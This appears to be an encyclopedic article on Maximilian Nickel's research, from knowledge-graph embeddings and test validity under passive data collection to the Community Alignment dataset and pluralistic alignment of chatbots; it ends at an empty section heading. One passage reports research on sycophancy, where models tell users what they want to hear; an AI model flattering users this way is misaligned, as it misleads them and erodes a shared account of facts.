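# Maximilian Nickel on pluralistic alignment and the Community Alignment dataset

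## Nickel's career and earlier research

Maximilian Nickel is a machine-learning researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Nickel first became known for methods that represent networks of facts and hierarchies of concepts as points in space, so that a computer can fill in missing facts by comparing the points. Nickel's more recent work is on AI systems that learn from people and in turn affect them. It includes Community Alignment, an open dataset of people's choices among chatbot answers. The dataset supports research on pluralistic alignment, which means designing models to represent or serve people with different values instead of following one pooled standard.

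*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset. Nickel is the last of the paper's fifteen authors, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher in this field. Lily Hong Zhang and Smitha Milli contributed equally as first authors, so the findings are the group's rather than Nickel's own.

Nickel worked as a research assistant at Siemens Corporate Technology from 2010 to 2013 and received a doctorate from the Ludwig Maximilian University Munich in 2013, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Maximilian Nickel*. Nickel then held a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT. According to Nickel's personal web page, Nickel joined FAIR in 2016 and was for a time its research area lead for Machine Learning and Society & Responsible AI. Nickel was a program chair of ICLR 2023, one of the main machine-learning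 conferences, according to the speaker biography in the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute Seminar*. The version of the Community Alignment paper dated February 23, 2026 still lists Nickel at FAIR.

### Knowledge graphs and RESCAL

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) uses the actor Leonard Nimoy as an example, with triples such as (LeonardNimoy, played, Spock) and (Spock, characterIn, StarTrek). If we draw each subject and object as a dot and each relation as a labelled arrow, the triples form a network. These networks are very large but very incomplete. Freebase, a public knowledge graph that volunteers helped to build, held over 40 million entities at the time of the review, but it lacked a place of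 birth for 71% of the people in it. Link prediction is the task of guessing the missing arrows from the existing ones.

Nickel's first method for this task was RESCAL, from the doctoral years in Munich. Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011), in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, arranged the facts as a stack of square tables, one table per relation. Each table has a row and a column for every entity, with a 1 where the graph contains the fact and a 0 where the fact is false or unknown. RESCAL approximates each table as a product of smaller ones:

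X_k ≈ A R_k Aᵀ

Here X_k is the n × n table for relation k in a graph with n entities. A is an n × r matrix, with r much smaller than n, and its i-th row lists the features of entity i. Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped. R_k is an r × r matrix that weights each pairing of a subject feature with an object feature for relation k. R_k can be asymmetric, so "Al was vice president to Bill" can get a different score from the reverse. Training adjusts A and every R_k until the products come close to the observed tables, with a penalty on large numbers to limit overfitting.

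The 2015 review works through a toy example with two features, "good actor" and "prestigious award". Alec Guinness has the values 0.9 and 0.2, and the Academy Award has 0.2 and 0.8. The matrix for "received award" contains 0.9 for the pairing of good actor with prestigious award and 0.1 everywhere else. Multiplying these gives the triple a score of 0.686, of which 0.648 comes from that pairing. A real model learns its features during training, and they are usually hard to interpret.

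Each entity has a single row in A, used for every relation and for both the subject and object positions, which lets information spread through the graph. In the 2011 paper's example, Bill's party is missing. His vice president, Al, belongs to Party X, and so does Lyndon, John's vice president. Al and Lyndon therefore get similar rows, which makes Bill's and John's rows similar. Because John belongs to Party X, the model gives Bill a high score for Party X too.

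To test this, Nickel and colleagues took US presidents and vice presidents, hid the party of a tenth of them at a time, and ranked the possible parties for each. RESCAL scored 0.78 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.16. CP, an older factorization without the shared rows, got 0.44. SUNS, another method, got 0.48, but rose to 0.74 once the researchers added the related person's party to its data by hand. RESCAL's advantage was therefore mostly that it could use this information without the manual step. The dataset was small and made for the purpose, and presidents nearly always share a party with their vice presidents, so the test is better evidence that the mechanism works than of how well RESCAL performs on ordinary data.

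### Holographic embeddings

RESCAL becomes expensive when a graph has many relations, because every R_k contains r² numbers. Nickel, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, got this down to a single list of numbers per relation. (An embedding is just the list of numbers that represents an entity.) They combine the embeddings a and b of two entities, each with d entries, by an operation called circular correlation:

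[a ⋆ b]_k = Σ_i a_i b_((k+i) mod d)

With d = 3 the result has three entries: a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, then a₀b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₀, then a₀b₂ + a₁b₀ + a₂b₁. These include all nine products of a feature of a with a feature of b, added up in three groups. A relation needs one weight per group, so it needs three weights where RESCAL needs nine, and in general d instead of d². The model multiplies each group by its weight, adds the results and applies the logistic function σ, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The output is the probability that the triple is true.

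Grouping makes the model less flexible, since two products in the same group must share a weight. Nickel, Rosasco and Poggio argue that the loss is small, because training can arrange the embeddings' features so that products which should count alike land in the same predefined group. The order of the two entities still matters, because a ⋆ b generally differs from b ⋆ a. A model needs this asymmetry to represent relations that run in only one direction.

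On FB15k, a benchmark of 14,951 Freebase entities and 1,345 relations, the best RESCAL model had 32.5 million parameters and the best holographic model had 3.3 million. The holographic model ranked the correct entity first in 40.2% of cases, against 23.5% for RESCAL and 29.7% for TransE, a simple method that treats a relation as a shift from one point to another. TransE was slightly better at ranking the correct entity in the top ten, at 74.9% against 73.9%. Nickel and colleagues reimplemented all the methods and trained them in the same way, so the comparison is fair. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) adapts the holographic model's operation to score relations between grammar symbols when a program learns a grammar from unannotated sentences.

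The review, published in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in 2016, divides the field into models that infer hidden features of entities, as RESCAL does, and models that use visible patterns in the graph, and it explains how to combine the two. A footnote covers a problem that Nickel returned to years later, which is that models reproduce the skew in the data they learn from. At the time, Wikipedia listed 10,306 male and 7,586 female American actors, but only 77 male Nigerian actors and no female ones, although Nigeria had the world's second-largest film industry.

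### Poincaré embeddings

RESCAL and holographic embeddings both place entities in ordinary flat space, which is a poor fit for hierarchies. In a tree where every node has several children, the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. The circumference of a flat circle grows only in proportion to its radius, so there is soon too little room for the lower levels. Adding dimensions makes more room, but it also adds parameters and increases overfitting. In hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature, the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius, so a whole tree fits into two dimensions, with each level on its own circle around the root.

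Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, worked with a version of hyperbolic space called the Poincaré ball. It consists of all points less than 1 away from the origin, and the distance between two points u and v is

d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

where ‖u‖ is the ordinary distance of u from the origin and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. When u approaches the edge of the ball, 1 − ‖u‖² approaches zero and the distance grows without limit. General concepts can therefore sit near the centre, fairly close to everything, and specific ones near the edge, far from everything except their own relatives. The distance from the centre then shows a concept's level in the hierarchy, and the distance between two concepts shows how similar they are. Nobody has to label which of two concepts is the more general.

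In a tree, the only path from one branch to another goes back through a common ancestor, and hyperbolic distance comes close to reproducing this. By the formula, the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are 5.20 apart, and each is 2.94 from the origin. A detour through the origin is 5.89 long, only 13% longer than the shortest path, while in flat space it would be 41% longer. The match improves further out. For (0.99, 0) and (0, 0.99), the shortest path is 9.89 and the detour is 10.59, a difference of 7%.

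Training needs one change to ordinary gradient descent. Near the edge of the ball a tiny move in the coordinates covers a long hyperbolic distance, so Nickel and Kiela shrink the steps there:

θ ← proj( θ − η · ((1 − ‖θ‖²)² / 4) · ∇_E )

θ is the point that the algorithm is moving, η is the learning rate and ∇_E is the ordinary gradient. The function proj pulls back any point that would leave the ball. At the centre the scaling factor is 0.25, and at 0.9 from the centre it is about 0.009, so steps there are some 28 times smaller. All points start close to the origin and spend the first ten passes through the data at a tenth of the normal learning rate. This gives them time to find a good direction before they move outward.

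The main test used WordNet, a lexical database in which nouns form a hierarchy (a dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal). The data contained 82,115 nouns and 743,241 pairs of a noun and one of its broader terms. For each pair, Nickel and Kiela ranked the true broader term against all the wrong ones by distance. They did this once after training on all the data and once for pairs held out of training.

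| Method | Dimensions | Mean rank, all data | Average precision, all data | Mean rank, held-out pairs | Average precision, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat distance | 200 | 1157.3 | 0.168 | 81.5 | 0.490 |
| Flat distance with a learned shift | 200 | 91.0 | 0.565 | 40.4 | 0.559 |
| Poincaré | 5 | 4.9 | 0.823 | 5.7 | 0.825 |

Five hyperbolic dimensions did far better than 200 flat ones, even though the learned shift gives the second method information about which noun is broader. However, WordNet is close to an ideal case for hyperbolic geometry. Nickel and Kiela also tried to predict links in four co-authorship networks of scientists. The hyperbolic advantage was clear at ten dimensions and mostly small at 100. On one network, flat distance did slightly better from 20 dimensions upward. Hyperbolic geometry seems to help mainly when the data is strongly hierarchical and the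 space has few dimensions.

### "No Free Delivery Service"

Nickel's later papers cover hyperbolic neural networks and generative models, and from about 2023 more of them deal with AI in society. The bibliography *Maximilian Nickel* includes papers on group fairness in social networks, on recommender systems that separate what people find useful from what they click on, and on ranking for public deliberation. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) is the most general of the later works and the only one from this period that Nickel wrote alone. In it, Nickel asks whether we can know that a model performs well, given how developers now collect data.

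Developers usually estimate how well a model will do in general by testing it on data held back from training. This works if the test data is a random sample of the cases we care about, but much modern data is not. Developers take what a social system happens to produce, such as text from the web or ratings of films that a recommender system chose to show. Nickel calls this passive data collection. It yields samples that are biased and also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people and items account for most of the observations while most have very few.

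Nickel then defines when a test can be trusted. His definition uses "possible worlds", which are complete versions of the facts that agree with the data and with our assumptions. For example, a possible world could be a full table of what each user would think of each film. A setting is test-valid if there is at least one model whose estimated error is within a tolerance ε of its true error with probability at least 1 − δ over the possible worlds. Since one model is enough, failing this test means that nobody can estimate any model's error that reliably in that setting.

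The central result is that whether observations can validate a model depends on the complexity of the world and the pattern of the observations. In a table of rank k, k numbers per user and k per film are enough to work out every rating. A higher rank means more complicated tastes. The observations form a graph with a dot for each user and each film and a line for each observed rating. The graph's k-core is its largest part in which every dot has at least k lines to other dots in that part. Nickel calls the graph k-connected if every dot is in its k-core (graph theorists normally use the term for something else). If the graph is not k-connected, the observed ratings cannot validate a model of a world with rank k.

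For example, suppose k is 3 and we know the three numbers for every film. A user who has rated two films gives us two equations for three unknowns, so we can change the user's numbers in a way that keeps the two known ratings the same but changes the predictions for other films by as much as we like. Even three ratings are not enough if one of the films has almost no other ratings, because that film's own numbers are then uncertain. This is why Nickel uses cores instead of counting ratings. He proves that in such cases the set of possible worlds is unbounded. If we draw the true world uniformly from this set, the chance that any error estimate falls within any fixed tolerance is zero. Statistical corrections for biased sampling do not avoid this problem, because they rely on the same observations.

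Heavy-tailed data makes this common. With parameters that match Book-Crossing, a dataset of book ratings, every user has enough ratings for a world of rank 8, but only 11.3% of users have enough for rank 20 and 0.2% for rank 100. Collecting more data in the same passive way fixes this very slowly. In one calculation, with ten million items and a typical heavy tail, a randomly chosen item would take at least 2 × 10²¹ draws on average to appear once.

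Nickel also ran an experiment on MovieLens 100k, a long-standing benchmark of film ratings, by fitting 100 different tables of rank 50 to the same observed ratings. All of them matched those ratings almost perfectly but disagreed widely on the unobserved ones. For half of the unobserved ratings, the largest gap between tables was above 77% of the worst possible error. The problem also affects some groups of users more than others. At rank 60, a test would be valid for 67% of the users who gave their occupation as technician and 14% of the homemakers, assuming the two groups have equally complex tastes. A recommender system could therefore look good on the benchmark without anyone being able to tell how well it served the homemakers.

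How much of this applies in practice depends on the strong assumption that all possible worlds are equally likely. Real ratings have a top and a bottom, and people with similar habits often like similar films, so many of the more extreme tables are implausible. Also, a uniform probability distribution over an unlimited space does not exist, so the "zero chance" makes sense only as a limit over larger and larger regions. Nickel defends the assumption by arguing that a test should rest on as few assumptions as possible. If we rule out worlds because we believe that people resemble each other, the test results depend on that belief, so using them to confirm it would be circular. That seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem does. We can still learn something about rarely observed people from passive data, as long as we have outside reasons for the assumptions we add.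 The MovieLens experiment is less dependent on treating all worlds as equally likely, because it produces actual tables that fit the data and disagree with each other, although it does not show how plausible each table is.

Nickel proposes deliberately collecting the missing observations. Based on the theory, new data points could be chosen either to raise the connectivity of the whole graph or to enlarge the core in which tests are already valid. Nickel thinks no single organisation could gather enough data, so the paper suggests participatory data curation, in which many people contribute, but does not test it. The people Nickel thanks for comments include Smitha Milli, later joint first author of the Community Alignment paper.

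### How a preference dataset tunes a chatbot

People who rate films and people whose choices shape chatbots can only react to the options a system shows them. To collect chatbot data, a developer samples several answers, usually two to four, from a language model for each prompt in a collection. An annotator, a person paid for the task, reads these answers, called the candidate set, and picks the best. The record of many such choices is a preference dataset.

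The developer can then use the choices in two ways. One is to fit a reward, a function r that gives a number to each answer y to a prompt x. In the most common version, the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

with the same logistic function σ as in holographic embeddings. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. The developer fits r so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce answers with a higher reward.

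The other way is to train the model directly on the preference data, without a reward function. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the chosen answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues tested both, along with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

In the standard form, the reward r depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the person who chose. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer a and 40% prefer answer b. The best fit is a reward difference of about 0.41 in favour of a, and tuning moves the chatbot towards a for all users, including those who prefer b.

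## One shared target or many

### The case for one target

One good reason to want a chatbot that follows the same standard with everyone is that outsiders can check it. If a company publishes how its model should behave, a journalist or regulator can compare the model's answers with the document, and a fault that turns up in one conversation probably affects other users too. A model that adapts to each user has in effect millions of versions, and nobody can inspect them all. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI defends its public description of model behaviour on similar grounds, as something concrete that people can examine and question.

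A shared standard also keeps safety limits in place regardless of what a user likes. A model that only learned each person's preferences would also learn the preference of someone who wants help planning an attack.

A model that learns from one person's choices can also learn to agree with that person, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. Two users who disagree then no longer get a common account of the facts. Shomik Jain, Charlotte Park and colleagues reported in 2026 that interaction context often increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Pooling the choices of many annotators gives some protection, because an answer that flatters one side's politics puts off annotators on the other side. It does not help against general praise, which nearly everyone enjoys.

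The standards companies publish are single targets, but they leave room for differences. OpenAI last revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revision groups the guidance under five values: following what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, respecting people's agency, and caring about them. It also adds guidance on memory and personalization. In the February 2025 version, users and developers could customize the model within limits they could not override, as OpenAI explained in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

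Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values and behaviour it intends for its model Claude. In *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, the newsletter writer learntechmaury quotes the constitution's passage on political differences. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, so Claude should engage respectfully with many perspectives and give balanced information. This is a way to serve people who disagree without giving each a different model.

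Developers pool preferences during training by fitting one reward to the choices of many annotators. Neither document is a tally of what users prefer.

### What pooling does to a minority

In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators prefer answer a and 40% prefer answer b, the pooled reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 looks like a mild preference. Tuning turns it into something much stronger. The developer wants answers with a high reward, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best solution to this trade-off is

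π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the tuned model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave a and b equally often, the tuned model's odds in favour of a are exp(0.405/β). With β = 0.05, which Zhang and colleagues used in most of their DPO runs, that is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The 40% who prefer b almost never get it.

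A stronger penalty preserves more disagreement. At β = 0.1 the odds are 58 to 1, and at β = 1 the model gives the two answers in the original 60 to 40 proportion. Real training tends to stop before it reaches the ideal solution, so an actual model would probably be less extreme, but nothing in the method protects the minority's answer. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme lack of diversity that results from a single target.

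The figure of 0.405 also doesn't show what kind of disagreement there was. The pooled reward is the same whether 60% of people firmly want a and 40% firmly want b, or everyone is nearly indifferent and picks a six times out of ten. A model that always gives a fails two users in five in the first case but does little harm in the second. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to record who made each choice and collect several choices from each person.

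### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic. An example from Zhang and colleagues helps to compare them. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want secular comfort. Suppose 60% prefer the secular answer and 40% the religious one.

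*Overton pluralism* means giving all the reasonable answers in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable. The grieving user would read about both faith and time as sources of healing, whichever one they had hoped to hear about. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbots already do some of this, because their long answers often include a few perspectives.

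*Steerable pluralism* means that the model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when someone directs it to. A user who mentions going to church would get the religious answer. Personalization extends this to individuals, and in principle it could satisfy everyone in the example. But it needs information about each user, and a model that guesses faith from a name or country will sometimes be wrong. It is also the form of pluralism most prone to the flattery problem.

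*Distributional pluralism* means that the model's answers match the spread of answers in a population, so it would give the religious answer 40% of the time. If the model does not know who is asking, only 52% of users get the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always gives the majority's answer. Matching a distribution makes more sense when a model has to represent a population, such as when it predicts survey results, than when it is comforting one person.

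It is not yet clear which techniques work best. One approach, Modular Pluralism, combines a main model with several others that each represent a community. On the health questions in *VITAL* (2025), simply prompting a model produced a better range of views than Modular Pluralism did. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give the range of views directly.

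Developers can also use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. This still produces a common answer, but the developer has to choose the rule for combining preferences. Suppose each group rates its favourite answer 1 and the other group's favourite 0, and everyone rates a mixed answer 0.55. A rule that maximizes the average rating picks the secular answer, which averages 0.6. A max-min rule, which maximizes the lowest group rating, picks the mixed answer. A rule that follows the wishes of one person drawn at random gives the secular answer 60% of the time.

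*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes that these rules express different ethical priorities, and more data cannot settle which is right. The same problem comes up when a developer decides whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that maximizing the average benefit can leave some groups below an acceptable minimum even when the budget could have met everyone's needs.

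### What Nickel and co-authors claim

In the Community Alignment paper, Zhang and colleagues list personalization, distributional approaches and social choice as strategies for pluralistic alignment, without favoring any of them. By including social choice, they count some forms of aggregation as pluralistic. They argue that all three strategies depend on being able to learn differing preferences. They also say they are not recommending steering models to "any and all preferences", and they refer to personalization "with bounds".

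Their claim about data is strongest for personalization and social choice, which require a record of who prefers what. It is weaker for Overton pluralism, because a developer can ask a model for several reasonable views without any preference dataset, as the prompting results in *VITAL* suggest. Someone still has to check whether the views in the answer are the ones people hold.

On this reading, supporters of a shared standard and supporters of pluralism disagree less about whether to aggregate than about what developers record before they do it and who sets the limits. A company can keep fixed safety rules and still collect data that shows how its users differ. But a rule against some kinds of answer may affect one population much more than another. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that researchers report what they have restricted, who made that decision and whether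 those restrictions suppress some groups disproportionately.

### A guarantee for minorities in comment rankings

Two other papers that Nickel co-authored make the position more precise. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines which comments a website should show at the top of a discussion. Sites often rank comments by popularity or civility, which can push out legitimate views. The paper keeps the site's ranking score but adds a condition from social choice theory called justified representation.

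If a site has n users and highlights k comments, the condition applies to every group of at least n/k users who all approve of at least one comment in common. At least one member of each such group must approve of a highlighted comment. For example, suppose 60 people approve of ten comments, 40 others approve of ten different ones, and the site highlights ten. Ranking by approval would highlight only the majority's comments. Under the condition, the group of 40 qualifies because n/k is 10, so the site must highlight at least one of the comments they approve of.

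This is only a minimum, since a proportional split would give the minority four places. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes stronger conditions intended to produce such a split at every length of the list. An advantage of justified representation is that the site needs no data on anyone's politics or ethnicity, because shared approvals define the groups.

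Revel and colleagues tested the condition on comments about campus protests from two sessions on Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on each other's. Each session had about 300 participants. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments using three scores. The first counted approvals. The second, diverse approval, was the lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The third came from Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's set of text classifiers, and measured qualities such as respect and reasoning. The table shows the best possible score divided by the score under the condition, so 1 means no loss.

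| Score | Questions that already met the condition | Users with no approved comment, before | Users with no approved comment, after | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 30% | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 100% | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

The score ratios are far below the theoretical worst case, which is 8 for diverse approval with eight comments and has no upper limit for a text classifier. Opinions probably fell into a few clusters, because one or two comments were always enough to meet the condition. The 1.18 for Perspective API overstates the loss in score from requiring representation. Its selections already met the condition on every question, so the best permitted selection was the original one, with a ratio of exactly 1. The loss came from the quick approximate algorithm that Revel and colleagues used, which first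 picks comments to cover the groups and then fills the remaining places by score.

The results depend on incomplete data because participants voted on only a few comments each, and Remesh predicted the rest of their votes. This raises the problem of unobserved ratings described in "No Free Delivery Service". Revel and colleagues also re-ranked old comments instead of testing the method on a live site.

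The guarantee does not apply directly to a chatbot that gives one answer. When k is 1, a group has to include every user to qualify, so a minority gets no protection. The guarantee fits a set of candidate answers better. With four candidates, any group that shares a preference and makes up at least a quarter of the annotators would qualify, including the 40% who want the religious answer. Zhang and colleagues similarly compare varied candidate sets to committee elections.

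### Where variation is useful

Variety doesn't help when a question has one right answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) sorts tasks into eight categories by how their answers should differ.

| Task | Example | Useful variation |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
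| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Different methods |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Different factual perspectives |
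| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Different creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Different views |

To see whether these categories match what people notice, Jain and colleagues asked 22 annotators to compare 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o. Half judged for themselves whether two answers differed meaningfully, and the other half used the category's definition. The majority verdicts of the two halves correlated at 0.90. Verdicts from language models given the definitions correlated with the unaided human verdicts at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for a measure based on embeddings and 0.63 for one based on vocabulary. The study was small, with five prompts per category, and it left out the mathematical problems because the annotators lacked the training.

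The researchers then generated five answers to each of 344 prompts with five models from 2024 and 2025. They compared general requests for variety, including the request for "diverse values" that Zhang and colleagues used, with instructions tailored to the task. On questions with one correct answer, the general requests produced about two different answers on average, so at least one had to be wrong. With the tailored instructions, the three commercial models consistently gave a single answer. On the mathematical problems, the tailored instructions produced two or three solution methods, while the general requests produced no real variety. The tailored instructions also increased variety on open-ended tasks in all five models.

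Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o could give more varied answers with almost no loss of quality, as scored with a checklist for each prompt. Scores from a general-purpose reward model had suggested a large loss. The smaller open-weight models lost more quality, perhaps because they identified the type of task correctly only about half the time.

This success comes partly from the design, because the tailored instructions ask for the same kind of difference that the evaluation measures. The agreement with unaided annotators makes this less worrying. The finding about factual questions matters for Community Alignment, whose prompts include requests for information as well as advice. Although an annotator can pass over a false candidate, a chatbot that varied its answers to factual questions would mislead some users.

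For advice, opinions and creative work, the case against a single aggregate target depends on two factual questions. The first is whether chatbots' default answers leave out preferences that many people hold. If they do not, users lose little under a shared target. The second is whether better data collection can capture the missing preferences, which personalization and social choice both need as input.

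## Whether models answer too much alike to learn from

Suppose a preference dataset includes the grieving user's prompt, but all four candidate answers offer secular comfort. An annotator who wants a religious answer will still pick one of them, and the dataset will record a preference the annotator doesn't hold. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the answers people choose with the answers models give by default. They found that different language models give answers that express the same values, which they call an algorithmic monoculture. The term first described many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

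### What people chose

Zhang and colleagues compared people and models on two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and acceptance of social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. These dimensions do not cover everything people disagree about, but the researchers treated them as a minimum, since a dataset that misses such broad differences will probably miss finer ones too.

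In a pilot on Remesh with about 200 people per country, these two dimensions separated people's preferences better than gender roles or individualism did. The polling company YouGov then recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts, drawn at random from 60 about everyday uses such as travel plans, headlines and personal advice. For each prompt, they picked one of four short answers. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three from answers the same model wrote to reflect different values. Two represented opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. Of the 60 prompts, 42 used an Inglehart–Welzel dimension.

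One prompt was a request for a three-day New York itinerary. The survival answer included famous landmarks, well-known restaurants and advice to avoid unfamiliar neighbourhoods. The self-expression answer included underground music venues in Brooklyn, and the balanced one mixed landmarks with free time to explore.

A secular-rational or self-expression choice scores 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's score on a dimension is the average of the scores for their choices. For example, two survival choices, one balanced choice and one self-expression choice give (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.375.

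People's scores varied widely within every country. Most were near the middle, but a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. But the spread of scores was much the same in all five countries, so the dimensions did not explain differences between countries as they do in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because their prompts were about everyday matters, while the original survey asks about God, abortion and national pride.

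### What the models wrote

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models from 2024 and early 2025, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen. Each model answered each prompt freely 20 times. A judge model, GPT-4o, then compared every answer with the balanced answer that people had seen. An answer scored 1 if it was more secular-rational (or more self-expressive) than the balanced one, 0 if it was less so, and 0.5 for a tie. On the survey's labelled answers, the judge was right 80% to 84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88% to 91% on the survival dimension, depending on the language.

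In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper about Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but more about free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi.

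The paper's best-known figure is that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. To compute it, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each of two dimensions and counted the people whose average scores were at least that high on both. If the lowest model scores were 0.5 and 0.6, a person with 0.7 and 0.65 would count, but a person with 0.9 and 0.4 would not. The 41% is therefore a share of people, and it does not mean that people would dislike 59% of the models' answers.

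The scoring also makes the models look more extreme than they are. The judge records a tie only when both answers come out exactly equally likely, so models rarely get the 0.5 that people could get by choosing the balanced answer. A model answer that is slightly more secular than the balanced one scores 1, the same as a person's choice of a strongly secular answer.

Six of the 18 prompts on the traditional dimension are factual questions, such as how the universe started or how mitochondria became part of human cells. The traditional answer about mitochondria credits a "divine hand". A model that gives the standard scientific account will usually count as secular-rational, which is hardly a failure to represent people.

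### How much of the human variation is real

The main analysis leaves out every case where a person picked the default Llama answer. People picked it in 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random picking among four answers would give 25%, so the default was popular, which could be a sign that a shared default already serves many people well.

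Zhang and colleagues reply that the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two options on that side and only one on the other. When they added the default choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still scored on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced.

The labels in the paper's appendix do not fit this account well. They mark the default as secular-rational on at least 13 of the 18 traditional-dimension prompts, but as self-expressive on only 4 of the 24 survival-dimension prompts, so one would expect the bigger shift on the traditional dimension. Some labels do not belong to their prompt's dimension, so the researchers probably used other labels for this analysis.

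People may also have chosen the default answer for reasons that have little to do with values. When the question is how to change a flat tyre, the default explains how to loosen the nuts and jack up the car. The survival answer offers a step-by-step guide but contains no steps, and the self-expression answer describes the job as meditative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may have used criteria other than the values in question. The same doubt applies to choices among the other three answers.

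Each person's score also rests on very few choices. Someone who sees 20 of the 60 prompts gets on average eight on the survival dimension and six on the traditional one. If this person had no relevant values and picked at random among the three answers that represent a position, a single choice would have a standard deviation of 0.41. The average of n choices would have a standard deviation of 0.41/√n, which is 0.14 for eight prompts and 0.17 for six. In the United States, dropping the default choices leaves only about three and two prompts if the dropped choices are spread evenly, which raises the figures to roughly 0.23 and 0.27. A good part of the visible spread among people could therefore be due to chance. This calculation is not in the paper, but it follows from the design.

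Chance also affects the 41% figure. If the models' lowest scores were 0.5 on both dimensions, 35% of people choosing at random would reach both scores with eight prompts on one dimension and six on the other. With three and two prompts, 42% would. We therefore cannot infer from the 41% how many people hold values that the models neglect. A better test would be whether people's scores on half of their prompts predict their scores on the other half.

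A model's score averages all 24 survival prompts and all 18 traditional ones, so chance alone would give it a standard deviation of only 0.08 to 0.10. Models would therefore look more uniform than people even if both chose in the same way. But chance scatters scores in all directions around the middle and cannot push 21 models towards the same quadrant, so the evidence that models share a lean is much stronger than the evidence that they vary less than people. Human scores centred on the middle, so people who passed over the default picked traditional and survival answers about as often as the opposite ones. Models seldom offer trads and survival answers unprompted, which is what matters for a preference dataset.

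### Negatively-correlated sampling

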